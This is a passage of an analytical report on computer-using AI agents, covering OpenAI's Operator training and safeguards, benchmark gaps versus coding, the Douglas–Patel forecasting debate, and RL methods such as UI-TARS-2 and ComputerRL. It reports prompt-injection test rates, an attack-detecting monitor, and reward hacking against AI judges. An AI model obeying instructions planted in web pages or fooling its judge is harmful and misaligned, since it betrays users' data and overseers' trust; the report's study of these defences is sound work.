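OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about the training. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, describes two stages of training on top of a GPT-4o base model. Supervised learning, partly on demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read screens and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning, error correction and handling of unexpected events. This is stated RL, the strongest of the four grades of evidence, although OpenAI did not disclose the number of tasks, the software the model practised on or the amount of computing power.

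OpenAI's launch post, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), compared the model with earlier systems that also used a screen, mouse and keyboard, and with others built specifically for browsing.

| Benchmark | CUA | Best earlier screen-based system | Best earlier browsing agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | not applicable | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
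| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | not given |

Claude scored 22.0% when allowed extra steps. OpenAI found that its own model also did better with more steps, so comparing its 38.1% with Claude's 14.9% would exaggerate the gap. The CUA had almost no lead over specialised browsing agents, and Mariner's reported 90.5% on WebVoyager was higher than the CUA's score. The CUA's advantage was that one method worked both in browsers and on the desktop.

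OpenAI also published success rates for a handful of repeated tasks. The model added a shopping list to the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three of ten. It completed a text-formatting exercise in an unfamiliar HTML editor four times out of ten. OpenAI explained that the model struggles with interfaces that were rare in its training and resorts to trial and error.

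This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account that Claude generalised quickly from training on a calculator and a text editor, but both can be true. Claude may have learned the basics of clicking and typing from very little training and still failed most OSWorld tasks. Higher scores may have required practice on a wider range of software.

Working through a screen made some tasks harder. When the CUA had to copy a long access key, it nearly always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, while GPT-4o had succeeded in 86% on a version of the task that OpenAI had not yet adapted to screen use.

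### What OpenAI did about the risks

OpenAI first measured how often the model made mistakes without safeguards. On 100 requests like those OpenAI expected from users, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The company then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and estimated that this and similar measures cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It also declined most banking transactions, and it paused on email sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

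To test for prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. Without defences, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in its prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. These rates don't measure how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose attacks that had already worked. Its staff reviewed the remaining failures and judged only one truly concerning.

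A separate monitoring model watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks devised by testers, and raised a false alarm on about one normal screen in 300. Shortly before, a testing session had turned up new attacks, and OpenAI found that the monitor was catching only 79% of the attacks in a test. OpenAI increased this to 99% within a day.

### When OpenAI began training

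OpenAI had a working computer-use model before it had a product, so at least part of the wait was a release delay. By mid-November it was planning a launch and had nearly finished a browser tool. Before the launch, its own staff tested a version without safeguards, and then outside testers in twenty countries tried to break a version with some safeguards. The prompt-injection scenarios also show that there were several earlier versions. This work would have taken at least weeks, though OpenAI did not give dates for it.

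The starting date is harder to establish. The February 2024 report shows that OpenAI was developing an agent, but a company can spend months on software, data collection and prompts before it trains a model. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4o until May 2024, so the February work must have used either an older model or an unreleased version of GPT-4o. OpenAI probably began training the model that became Operator between early 2024 and that autumn.

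There is even less evidence about the RL stage. OpenAI credited progress in reasoning from its o-series models, the first of which came out in September 2024. This suggests it applied recent methods, but it could have been using them internally for some time.

Neither company gave a starting date for its training, so the order of release does not show which one trained the skill first. OpenAI was probably still training its model for safety during part of the time it withheld it. Better prompting accounts for only part of the fall in the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote that it had also made the model itself more robust.

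### Weighing the two safety arguments

The companies agreed about catastrophic risk. Anthropic kept its model at Level 2, and OpenAI rated the CUA "low" for both biological threats and autonomous replication. They differed over ordinary harm to users, which Anthropic's argument about safety levels hardly addresses. A model that is bad at office work and far too weak to help with a biological weapon can still forward someone's private email if a web page contains instructions to do so.

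Anthropic's argument also supports starting safety work early more clearly than it supports releasing early, since a lab can study prompt injection in-house, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's results support Anthropic's view that outside exposure is valuable. The external testers avoided causing real harm and sometimes worked on mock websites, and OpenAI conceded that their findings might not capture the worst risks. It gave this as a reason to start with a small group of users and use their experience to strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) also reports that OpenAI described the slow release as a safety measure. Both companies thought they had to learn from real use, but they disagreed about how much protection to build first.

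That disagreement came partly from the difference in products. OpenAI was selling to consumers who would let the agent into their shopping and email accounts, while Anthropic was offering a tool to developers and advising them to run it in isolation. A company could reasonably accept a less protected model for the developer tool. But developers could ignore the advice, and Anthropic's staff could see the appeal of doing so. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model has a browser already logged into a company's systems, and Schluntz said he was most excited about that setup because a customer-service team could use it within a day.

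Zaremba was wrong that Anthropic had released its agent without any safety mitigations, but Anthropic had left much of the protection to developers. It published no prompt-injection rate, so outsiders could not compare its model with OpenAI's on that measure. Neither company was neutral, since OpenAI would benefit if people saw its delay as caution and Anthropic had an interest in the argument that early release is safer.

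OpenAI's wait reduced the risk from prompt injection but did not remove it, and more time would not have solved the problem. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that such attacks may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. A lab therefore has good reason to delay a release until its defences suit the particular product, but little reason to wait until prompt injection is no longer a threat. It also has little reason to delay training, because it needs a trained model to find out which attacks work and whether its defences stop them.

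On this evidence, Anthropic had the better argument for training early and letting developers experiment in isolation, but OpenAI was right to want more protection before giving an agent to consumers. When OpenAI opened the CUA to developers in March 2025, it supplied a ready-made container and recommended isolation and human oversight, much as Anthropic had the previous October. It also kept Operator's checks for prompt injection.

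## The 2025 argument over why computer use lagged behind coding

By mid-2025 the best AI models could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, but still failed more than half of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld. Sholto Douglas, who worked on RL at Anthropic, said labs had put their people on coding first because it was worth more and easier to improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought computer use was much harder to train than Douglas suggested. Both men made forecasts for specific dates, some of which have now passed.

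### How large the gap was

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. By the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which has roughly this form:

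P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half.

METR's main figures come from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, it applied the same method to benchmarks from other fields. The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour and a half on software tasks and similar horizons in mathematics. Their horizon on visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to two minutes.

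A simpler comparison gives much the same answer. According to the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people completed about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. A model that fails slightly more than half of two-minute tasks should have a horizon somewhat below two minutes.

The ratio is less precise than it looks. METR had less data for the other fields, and OSWorld's tasks are nearly all short, so they provide little evidence of how success falls with length. The measure also depends on how quickly people work. Someone who can see a button at a glance will finish a ten-click task in under a minute, so the task counts as very short even if finding the button is the hardest part for a model. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. Software horizons were doubling every four to seven months,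 and a factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings. If computer use improved at the same pace, it was roughly two to four years behind.

Journalists who tried the products were also disappointed. For *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) gave OpenAI's Operator a list of 16 groceries. On its second attempt, Operator took more than 30 minutes and needed several interventions to fill the online shopping cart, which Lee did by hand in less than four minutes. A month later, in *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) found OpenAI's next product dramatically better. It read 15 of the 16 items correctly and could add all of them to a cart, but at one point it gave up because its own security system had blocked the grocer's login page.

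### Douglas's explanation

In May 2025, Patel interviewed Douglas and Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Douglas said he had expected models to be a little better at computer use by then, but he called the shortfall "a sort of temporary lapse".

Patel made a less hopeful comparison, to a simple statistical language model that researchers trained on two trillion tokens in 2007. In hindsight it was a step towards today's models, but much of what made them work was still missing. Patel suggested that computer use might be at the same stage, where demonstrations hint at something useful but building it will take new techniques, more computing power and different data.

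Douglas replied that computer use was not fundamentally different from software engineering. He argued that a lab can turn a screenshot into tokens, and that models can already pick out objects in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The only difference he saw was that computer use is "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops" than mathematics and coding. He was referring to RL with a clean signal of success, such as a unit test. When Patel raised the cost of processing images, Douglas said it wasn't that bad.

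He also argued that no lab had a thousand people trying as hard as they could to improve computer use. Labs were growing quickly, were short of trained people and did everything under time pressure. Coding was immensely valuable and somewhat more tractable, so it made sense to assign the next available researcher to it.

Douglas's last reason was researchers' taste. They like to work on the kinds of intelligence they admire in themselves, and he thought this was why mathematics and competitive programming came first. They respect a model that can beat them at AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, but are less impressed by one that builds a better spreadsheet.

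Bricken agreed that labs had more good ideas than people. He was mentoring one project in an Anthropic fellowship programme but had five he wanted someone to take on, even though his team had grown sixfold since he joined. When Patel asked about an agent that could click through tax software and search a user's email, Douglas said that "one person-month of effort" would solve it.

Patel had a point that a shortage of staff is a weak excuse for not training a skill if one person could produce it in a month and millions of people would pay for it. Either the estimate of a month's work was too low, or labs expected the skill to be less valuable than Patel did. Lee's argument supports the second possibility. He expected agents to eventually overcome their slowness and mistakes, but he didn't expect the products to become popular, because he thought having an agent use a website gives the user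 little that the website doesn't already offer.

The word "slightly" also understates the work, because someone has to build the programs that score desktop tasks. But adding people can solve that problem, and so can using AI coding agents like those that wrote CUA-Gym's tasks. This supports Douglas's view that the obstacle was effort and not a missing discovery.

Taste is the hardest of Douglas's reasons to test. Mathematics problems have known answers and need no images, browsers or virtual machines, so labs would probably have started with them regardless of what their researchers admired. The spreadsheet example supports Douglas better, since spreadsheet work is commercially valuable and at least partly checkable. But a lab still has to write the checks, and that effort could explain the neglect as much as taste does.

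### When concentrating effort pays

Douglas said that the value of a domain rises faster and faster, "super exponential" in his words, as a lab gets closer to solving it. This matters because, even if coding is worth more overall, that alone does not justify neglecting computer use. A lab should still move a few people to computer use if the first few would achieve a lot there.

Suppose that a lab has ten units of effort and that coding and computer use are equally valuable. It can put all ten units into coding or five into each.

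| How value grows with effort | All ten units on one domain | Five units on each |
|---|---|---|
| Effort squared | 100 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| Square root of effort | 3.2 | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.5 |

The lab does twice as well by concentrating as by splitting if returns accelerate, but splitting is better if returns diminish. These return curves are invented, and nobody outside the labs knows the real ones.

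Douglas's claim does not settle which row applies, because it describes how value depends on the model's quality but not how quality depends on effort. Suppose that value grows as the fourth power of quality, and quality as the square root of effort. Value then grows as effort squared, so concentrating effort produces more value than splitting it evenly. Now suppose that value grows as the square of quality, and quality as the fourth root of effort. Value still accelerates as the model improves, but it grows only as the square root of effort, so an even split produces more. A lab should concentrate only if the gains from a nearly finished product outweigh the increasing effort each improvement takes.

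There is good reason to think that an agent's value accelerates as its reliability improves. Su (2025) estimated in *Computer Use* that many uses of an autonomous agent require it to finish at least 95% of tasks. If an agent has to get 20 steps right, 98% reliability at each step gives it a 67% chance of finishing, and 99% gives it an 82% chance. It needs about 99.7% per step to reach 95%. A user who has to redo one task in five may not bother with the agent at all, so most of the value comes from the last small improvements.

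But accelerating returns apply to computer use as much as to coding, so they can explain why a lab would concentrate on one domain but not why it would choose coding. To explain that choice, Douglas needs his other two premises, that coding was worth more and that it was easier to improve. The illustration also leaves out an advantage of coding, which is that better coding models help the labs themselves. Bricken said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was making everyone there more productive. If some of that extra productivity goes into building computer-use environments, putting coding first may delay computer use by less than the staffing suggests.

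Douglas claimed that each additional researcher was worth more on coding. This is narrower and more plausible than the extreme version of the argument, that labs put everyone on coding, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both trained and released computer-use models by January 2025.

### The space-launch comparison

Earlier in the interview, Patel asked why Anthropic spent so little on RL. He recalled its chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the figure at around $1 million, when a base model cost hundreds of millions. Douglas answered that a lab should make sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a very large training run. He compared the decision to timing a space mission, since a crew that leaves today may arrive after one that waits for a faster ship.

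He was talking about RL in general. He did not expect the delay to last, because every lab was already scaling up. He also said that a lab can add RL in stages, whereas a mistake halfway through pretraining can ruin the whole run. OpenAI, for example, released its reasoning model o1 and then used about ten times as much computing power on RL for o3.

A short calculation shows when waiting would bring the result sooner. Suppose that a training run would take L years if it began today, and that better methods shorten it at a continuous rate g per year. A lab that waits t years finishes after

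T(t) = t + L·e^(−gt)

Waiting a little reduces the total only if g × L is greater than 1. If methods become twice as efficient every year, g is about 0.69, so the run must last more than about 17 months for waiting to reduce the total. For a six-month run, efficiency would have to improve more than sevenfold a year. The CUA-Gym run described earlier took about five days.

So the comparison gives labs little reason to delay an ordinary RL run if they want the result as early as possible. It works better as an argument about money, because a lab that waits may get the same result for much less and avoid spending heavily on a flawed algorithm. The comparison also assumes that the technology improves during the wait. A lab working on computer use could expect better base models and algorithms from its other projects, but it would get better practice environments only if someone built them.

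### Patel's three objections

Patel published his reply, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, in June 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast, and the experience had made him more doubtful. Patel (2025) mainly argues that models do not learn on the job as people do. He also gave three reasons to expect slow progress on computer use, while stressing that he wasn't an AI researcher.

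His first objection was the length of rollouts. As tasks get longer, an agent may have to work for two hours, processing images the whole time, before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. This can slow training even when computing power is plentiful, because more machines allow more attempts per update but don't shorten the wait. The CUA-Gym run made 1,000 updates to its model in about five days, or one every seven minutes. If each update had to wait for a two-hour rollout, 1,000 updates would take 83 days.

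Labs can train on long tasks more efficiently by giving partial credit along the way, starting some attempts halfway through a task, or updating the model while other attempts are still running. Coding agents also need long rollouts, and they kept improving. In August 2025, METR added GPT-5 to its results with an estimated time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Long rollouts do make training more expensive, but they do not explain why computer use fell behind coding unless its slower steps and images made the problem much worse.

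The second objection was that language models had a vast amount of internet text to train on, but there is no comparable collection of data on people using computers. Patel quoted the start-up Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in digital form in 1980. But he acknowledged that text alone might teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work, that RL might need less data than he thought, and that models that write good web pages could generate their own practice interfaces.

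Earlier results support part of this. Claude generalised quickly in 2024, which suggests that it already had much of the necessary knowledge, and CUA-Gym shows that developers can make practice material instead of collecting it. But the Computer-Using Agent's trouble with rare interfaces suggests that the missing data still made models less reliable on unfamiliar software.

Patel's third objection was that even simple ideas take a long time to make work. The RL method behind reasoning models looks simple, since it trains the model on math and coding problems with checkable answers, but by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. (The first version of o1 came out in September 2024, about eighteen months after GPT-4.) He expected computer use to be harder because it involves images and much less data.

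Patel and Douglas disagreed most about whether computer use needs its own training method. If it does, the history of o1 is a fair guide and progress could take years. Douglas thought it needed only the existing method with new environments, which would mean labs have already done most of the work. The CUA-Gym results partly support him, since ordinary RL was enough to improve its smaller model on OSWorld-Verified. But those tasks are short, and Patel was writing about week-long projects.

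The two explanations also overlap. Douglas favoured coding partly because it was more tractable, which means computer use was harder. But Douglas expected the gap to close quickly if a lab moved a large team to computer use, and Patel did not.

### Moravec's paradox and verifiable work

Yu Su, who studies computer-use agents at Ohio State University, compared computer use's lag behind coding to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. An early example dates from the summer of 1966, when researchers at MIT asked a group of students to write a program that could describe the objects in an image. The project seemed manageable because computers could already prove theorems and play good checkers, but captioning images took about another fifty years. The usual explanation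 for the paradox is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while symbolic reasoning had far less time to evolve.

Su saw a modern version of this in 2025. Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but completed only about 30% to 60% of the mostly simple tasks in computer-use benchmarks. He argued that clicking and typing are the smallest part of using a computer. The screen only partly shows the program behind it, and the agent has to work out that program's rules as it goes. For example, one shop asks for a login before the delivery address, while another takes payment first and creates an account afterwards. An issue in GitHub is called a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello.

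People also rely on knowledge that isn't on the screen, such as which brand of coffee they like and who has to approve a purchase. Some systems take months to learn. Su's example was the control panel for Amazon's cloud services, which has hundreds of tools. He doubted that a general agent could pick up such knowledge without learning continually on the job, which was also Patel's main concern.

Moravec's paradox describes the pattern better than it explains it, because evolution did not prepare anyone to use a web form. Designers built graphical interfaces around abilities that people already had, such as spotting a coloured button, so some of what looks easy to a person is easy because of the designer's work. Su's list of hidden rules and missing context is the stronger part of his argument, and it challenges Douglas directly. If every program has its own rules and context, training on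 some programs may not carry over to the rest. Su acknowledged that he did not know whether practice in simulated software would generalise to real software, and included this among the questions he would be watching.

His definition of computer use included agents that work through APIs and command lines as well as those that use a screen and mouse. Some of the difficulties he described, especially missing context, would therefore remain even if an agent never used a screen.

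Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on OpenAI's early browser agents, gave an account closer to Douglas's. In a November 2025 post that Willison quoted, he wrote that a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable. That means a lab must be able to start again, make many attempts and score each one automatically. Desktop software can meet all three conditions, but meeting each one takes more resources than it does with a text terminal.

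In April 2026, Karpathy added a commercial reason while explaining why OpenAI's coding model could reorganise a whole codebase when its voice mode stumbled over simple questions (Willison, 2026). He wrote that coding has rewards a program can verify and is worth more to business customers, so the biggest fraction of the team works on it. He gave no staffing figures and did not mention computer use, but the same reasoning applies. Office work on a computer could also be very valuable to businesses, so on this account computer use lagged because labs found it harder to score.

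In Big Technology's April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman also said that OpenAI was looking for the most important applications "because we can't focus on everything". He was talking about the company's overall strategy, so his remark is evidence that labs have to prioritize, but not that they put less effort into computer use as a result.

### How the forecasts turned out

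Patel pressed his guests for predictions with dates, and he made one of his own a few weeks later.

| Task | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a day of a junior engineer's coding | Douglas: between the end of 2025 and May 2026 | Met on METR's tasks, at 50% reliability |
| Three edits in sequence in Photoshop | Douglas: by May 2026 | Likely within reach if the user specifies the edits, but unproven for May |
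| Booking a flight | Douglas: by May 2026 | Possible, but not "totally solved" |
| Filling in company expense reports | Douglas: by the end of 2026 | Not yet due |
| A small business's taxes from start to finish | Patel: even odds by 2028 | Not yet due |

Douglas's forecast was more accurate for coding than for computer use. This could mean that computer use was harder than he thought, but the same result would also follow from his own explanation if labs kept most of their people on coding.

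Patel asked whether an agent would be able to open Photoshop, select a particular photo and apply three effects in sequence, and Douglas answered "Totally." By March 2026 Anthropic was offering computer use as a research preview, and PetaPixel's *‘Claude, Resize These Photos’* (2026) suggested using it for chores such as renaming layers or applying the same edit to many images. But *PSBench* (2026) tested agents on 600 tasks in Photoshop itself, and the best system completed 18.09% of the difficult ones.

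The most informative test came in November 2026. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GoldiBench*, gave agents a starting image and, in most conditions, a target image that the researchers had made with one to five editing steps. The tests used five open-source programs, including the photo editor darktable and the image editor GIMP, but not Photoshop. The researchers scored each result R by how much of the colour difference ΔE between the start S and the target T the agent had removed:

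closeness = 1 − ΔE(R, T) / ΔE(S, T)

An exact match scored 1, and leaving the image unchanged scored 0. To pass, an agent needed a score of at least 0.75 and a small remaining difference.

When the instructions named the tools and the exact settings, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 99% of the tasks through the graphical interface and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 90%. When the instructions named only the tools and the agent had to judge how strongly to apply each effect, the rates fell to 14% and 33%. When the agent had only the target image, they fell to 9% and 18%. So Douglas was right about edits that users spell out, at least in similar programs and by November. The results do not show whether he was right by May. Also, most people asking for an edit describe a look rather than list settings. In two online communities where people request edits, Yang and colleagues found that 99% to 100% of requests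 named no tool.

The study also illustrates why it is hard to train models to do some computer work. Many benchmarks use another AI model to judge an edited image. Yang and colleagues tested the judging method from *PSBench* and found that it passed 55% of edits made at half the correct strength and 58% of those made at triple the correct strength. A lab that used such a judge in training would often reward its model for making the wrong edit. Measuring how far an edit is from a known target solves this, but someone has to create the targets first, and only 9% of the candidate tasks the researchers generated passed their checks.

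By April 2026, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had its own agent that could carry out multistep edits with tools from several Adobe programs, according to Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026). A customer who wants a finished photo may not care whether an agent clicked through the menus, so a company that owns the software can meet much of the demand without general computer use.

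Patel suggested that flight booking would be "totally solved" by the same date, and Douglas agreed. In March 2026, Thornhill wrote in *AI travel agents?* that companies were still developing such services and would need time to make them secure and reliable.

By November agents could handle a booking, though not always well. A reporter for AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. It clicked through dozens of screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, then filled in the passenger form and asked for permission before buying. Google's ordinary AI search found a flight $138 cheaper in under ten seconds but left the booking to the user. Meta's Muse agent found the same cheaper fare in three minutes and offered to book it. According to AFAR, agents like Muse use direct connections to airline systems,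 while those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity click through websites. This was one reporter testing one route, but the agent that clicked through screens was by far the slowest.

Limited skill was one obstacle, but a lab could train an excellent booking agent and still find that some airlines refused it and few travellers wanted it. United Airlines banned outside AI agents from making reservations that month, citing security risks and federal rules, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported. United's chief executive also said that he did not want to create another middleman. The Business Times' *Last to board* blamed the travel industry's old and incompatible systems more than the AI. Demand for agents was also tiny at Uber. According to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, Uber handled 320 million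 trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and AI agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides.

Douglas said that by the end of 2026 models would "absolutely" be able to fill in receipts reliably for company expense reports. That deadline is a few weeks away. A fair test would give an agent a real employee's email and receipts and compare the finished report with one an accountant prepared, because filling in the form is only part of the job.

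Douglas was much more cautious about taxes than Patel's essay suggests. Patel wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected an agent to handle a person's whole tax return by the end of 2026, including finding receipts and making decisions about business expenses. In the interview, Douglas said this would happen "if someone cares about it" enough to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. He thought an agent could click through the software by May 2026, but he did not expect people to be able to trust it with their taxes by then. Bricken said the task was not that hard, but that someone would have to connect the agent to all the necessary accounts.

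Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. In spring 2026, models were still getting the tax rules wrong. The New York Times gave eight fictional tax situations to four chatbots, and their answers were off by more than $2,000 on average, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026). Futurism's *Tax-Bot Cometh* identified the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In a separate test, NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* found that chatbots sometimes told users to file in the wrong state.

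These errors support Douglas's caveat that a lab would have to train specifically on the tax code. But the New York Times gave the chatbots the forms they needed, so its test left out tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices, the part of Patel's forecast that most depends on computer use.

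## Published methods for computer-use reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 Dwarkesh Patel expected computer use to take years of research, while Sholto Douglas thought existing RL methods would work once labs had built the practice environments. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about their training to show who was right, but Chinese companies and universities have published far more. Since August 2025, teams at ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and elsewhere have described how they collected data, ran the practice machines and scored the attempts, and several report results from before and after RL.

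### How ByteDance collected data for UI-TARS-2

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has released a series of computer-use models called UI-TARS. The first, released in January 2025, completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, it learned partly from comparing successful attempts with failed ones. UI-TARS-1.5 reached 42.5% that spring. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), published in September, describes a successor with 230 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), of which it uses 23 billion at a time.

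ByteDance started with tutorials, videos and recordings from the internet, but there weren't enough of them, and many showed what people clicked without explaining why. So the company installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud while they worked. Software transcribed the audio, and a language model turned the transcript into readable reasoning for each action. In an earlier pilot, people had been asked to add their reasons afterwards, but they could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. ByteDance recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to attempt unfamiliar ones, so the recordings also show people looking things up and trying again.

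For supervised fine-tuning, the latest version of the model proposed an action at each step, and an annotator either accepted it or substituted a better one. These recordings cover situations that the model itself gets into, which ordinary demonstrations often miss.

Training then ran in cycles of more pretraining on a broad mix of material, supervised fine-tuning on the best examples, and RL. At the end of each cycle, the new model produced fresh attempts. Those that passed a quality check went into the next round of fine-tuning, and the rest went into the pretraining mix.

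### Tasks, machines and scoring

UI-TARS-2 trained on three main kinds of task. The first was answering obscure questions by browsing the web. A program wrote the questions by taking facts from sources such as Wikipedia, removing the most revealing ones and having a language model make the rest vaguer. One question asks which record label signed a band identified only by details such as the towns its members came from. UI-TARS-2 had to find the answers by looking at pages on screen, without a search API.

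For the second kind, ByteDance had AI models work out what 690 websites were for and write tasks for them, leaving out sites that required a login. The third kind was browser games, some written by a language model. Short scripts read the score directly from each running game.

Several thousand virtual machines ran Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The games ran in browsers, with several in each container, and ByteDance replaced the browser's clock functions so it could speed up time or pause a game at the start. OpenAI's Universe, by contrast, could run only in real time.

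Scoring was hardest for the website tasks, which had neither a reference answer nor a program to check the result. ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself as the judge, giving it the text of the whole attempt and the last five screenshots to score whether the task had succeeded. On 300 attempts labelled by people, the judge achieved an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines the share of real successes that the judge passes with the share of its passes that are real successes. A judge would get this score if, for example, it passed 88% of the real successes and one in five of its passes was wrong. ByteDance did not publish the two shares separately but acknowledged a relatively high rate of false passes.

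Training worked even though the judge sometimes rewarded failed attempts. ByteDance's explanation, which it did not test, is that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, so rewarding it still reinforces some good behaviour. The greater danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to fool the judge. ByteDance inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial sign of it. Scores also rose on outside benchmarks that did not use this judge, which is stronger evidence against reward hacking.

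Such judges will probably remain necessary. As *OSReward* (2026) points out, many real tasks have no outcome that a program can check.

### Keeping the training stable

UI-TARS-2 updated the model as soon as enough attempts were complete and left the others running for a later update. Ordinary RL training updates the model only after every attempt in a batch has finished, so the slowest attempt delays each update.

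ByteDance used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a value model alongside the agent to predict how much reward an attempt will go on to earn. PPO favours actions that turn out better than predicted. In early experiments the predictions were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards, so they pushed training in the wrong direction. ByteDance fixed this by first training the value model on attempts collected from a frozen agent, and started training the agent once the predictions were reliable.

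Long attempts caused another problem. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far back from a result the credit reaches. ByteDance made it depend on the length l of the attempt in tokens:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

λ is 0.98 for an attempt of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Credit fades over roughly 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 50 and 500 tokens respectively. This is about 5% of the attempt at any length, so the value model has to assign credit over the rest. ByteDance also let the probability of rarely chosen actions rise further in a single update so that the model would keep exploring.

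ByteDance trained separate copies of its model on browsing, websites, games and other tasks, then took a weighted average of their parameters. It used this method because training on everything at once was unstable and took too much compute. On tasks that needed several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialized copy.

### What RL added to UI-TARS-2

| Test | Before RL | After RL |
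|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (300 browser tasks) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (116 phone tasks) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| 15 browser games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

Most of the computer tasks used for RL were in a browser, so the gains on desktops and phones suggest that what the model learned there carried over. The OSWorld gain is modest, about 17 more tasks out of 369. But these figures probably understate what RL contributed overall, because the "before" model had already been fine-tuned on attempts by RL-trained models from earlier cycles. Game scores improved most on average, though three of the fifteen fell.

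RL also taught the model to finish website tasks in fewer steps and write less reasoning at each step. ByteDance suggests that in a GUI, trying something is often more useful than thinking for longer.

Some tasks remained poorly suited to a graphical user interface (GUI). On the English version of BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% with the GUI alone and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools.

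### ComputerRL: adding programming interfaces

In *COMPUTERRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, argue that GUIs suit people better than machines. Their method centers on giving the agent APIs for common Ubuntu programs as well as a mouse and keyboard. A language model wrote the APIs by reading example tasks, identifying missing functions, coding them and correcting them until they passed tests. In one spreadsheet example, the agent fills in a monthly sales table by setting the cells directly.

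Adding APIs helped even without training. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on OSWorld was 11.2% with the GUI alone and 26.2% with APIs added. For office programs it rose from 6.2% to 27.9%, but for workflows across several programs it rose only from 7.5% to 10.8%. ComputerRL's scores therefore reflect more than computer use as this report defines it.

The team also had to rebuild OSWorld's software, which froze and lost network connections when many virtual machines ran at once. Their version ran lighter virtual machines across a cluster of servers and could run several thousand at a time.

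Training began with imitation. Closed commercial models attempted each task several times, and the team kept the successes. For tasks that no single model could solve, the team picked a model at random to choose each action, which sometimes worked. In total, the team collected more than 180,000 correct steps to imitate.

### One update, worked through

For the RL stage, Lai and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method of comparing attempts within a group that the first section described. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it for mathematics, and it needs no value model. The ComputerRL version compares individual steps. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

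J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ min( ρᵢⱼAᵢⱼ , clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢⱼ ) − β·D ]

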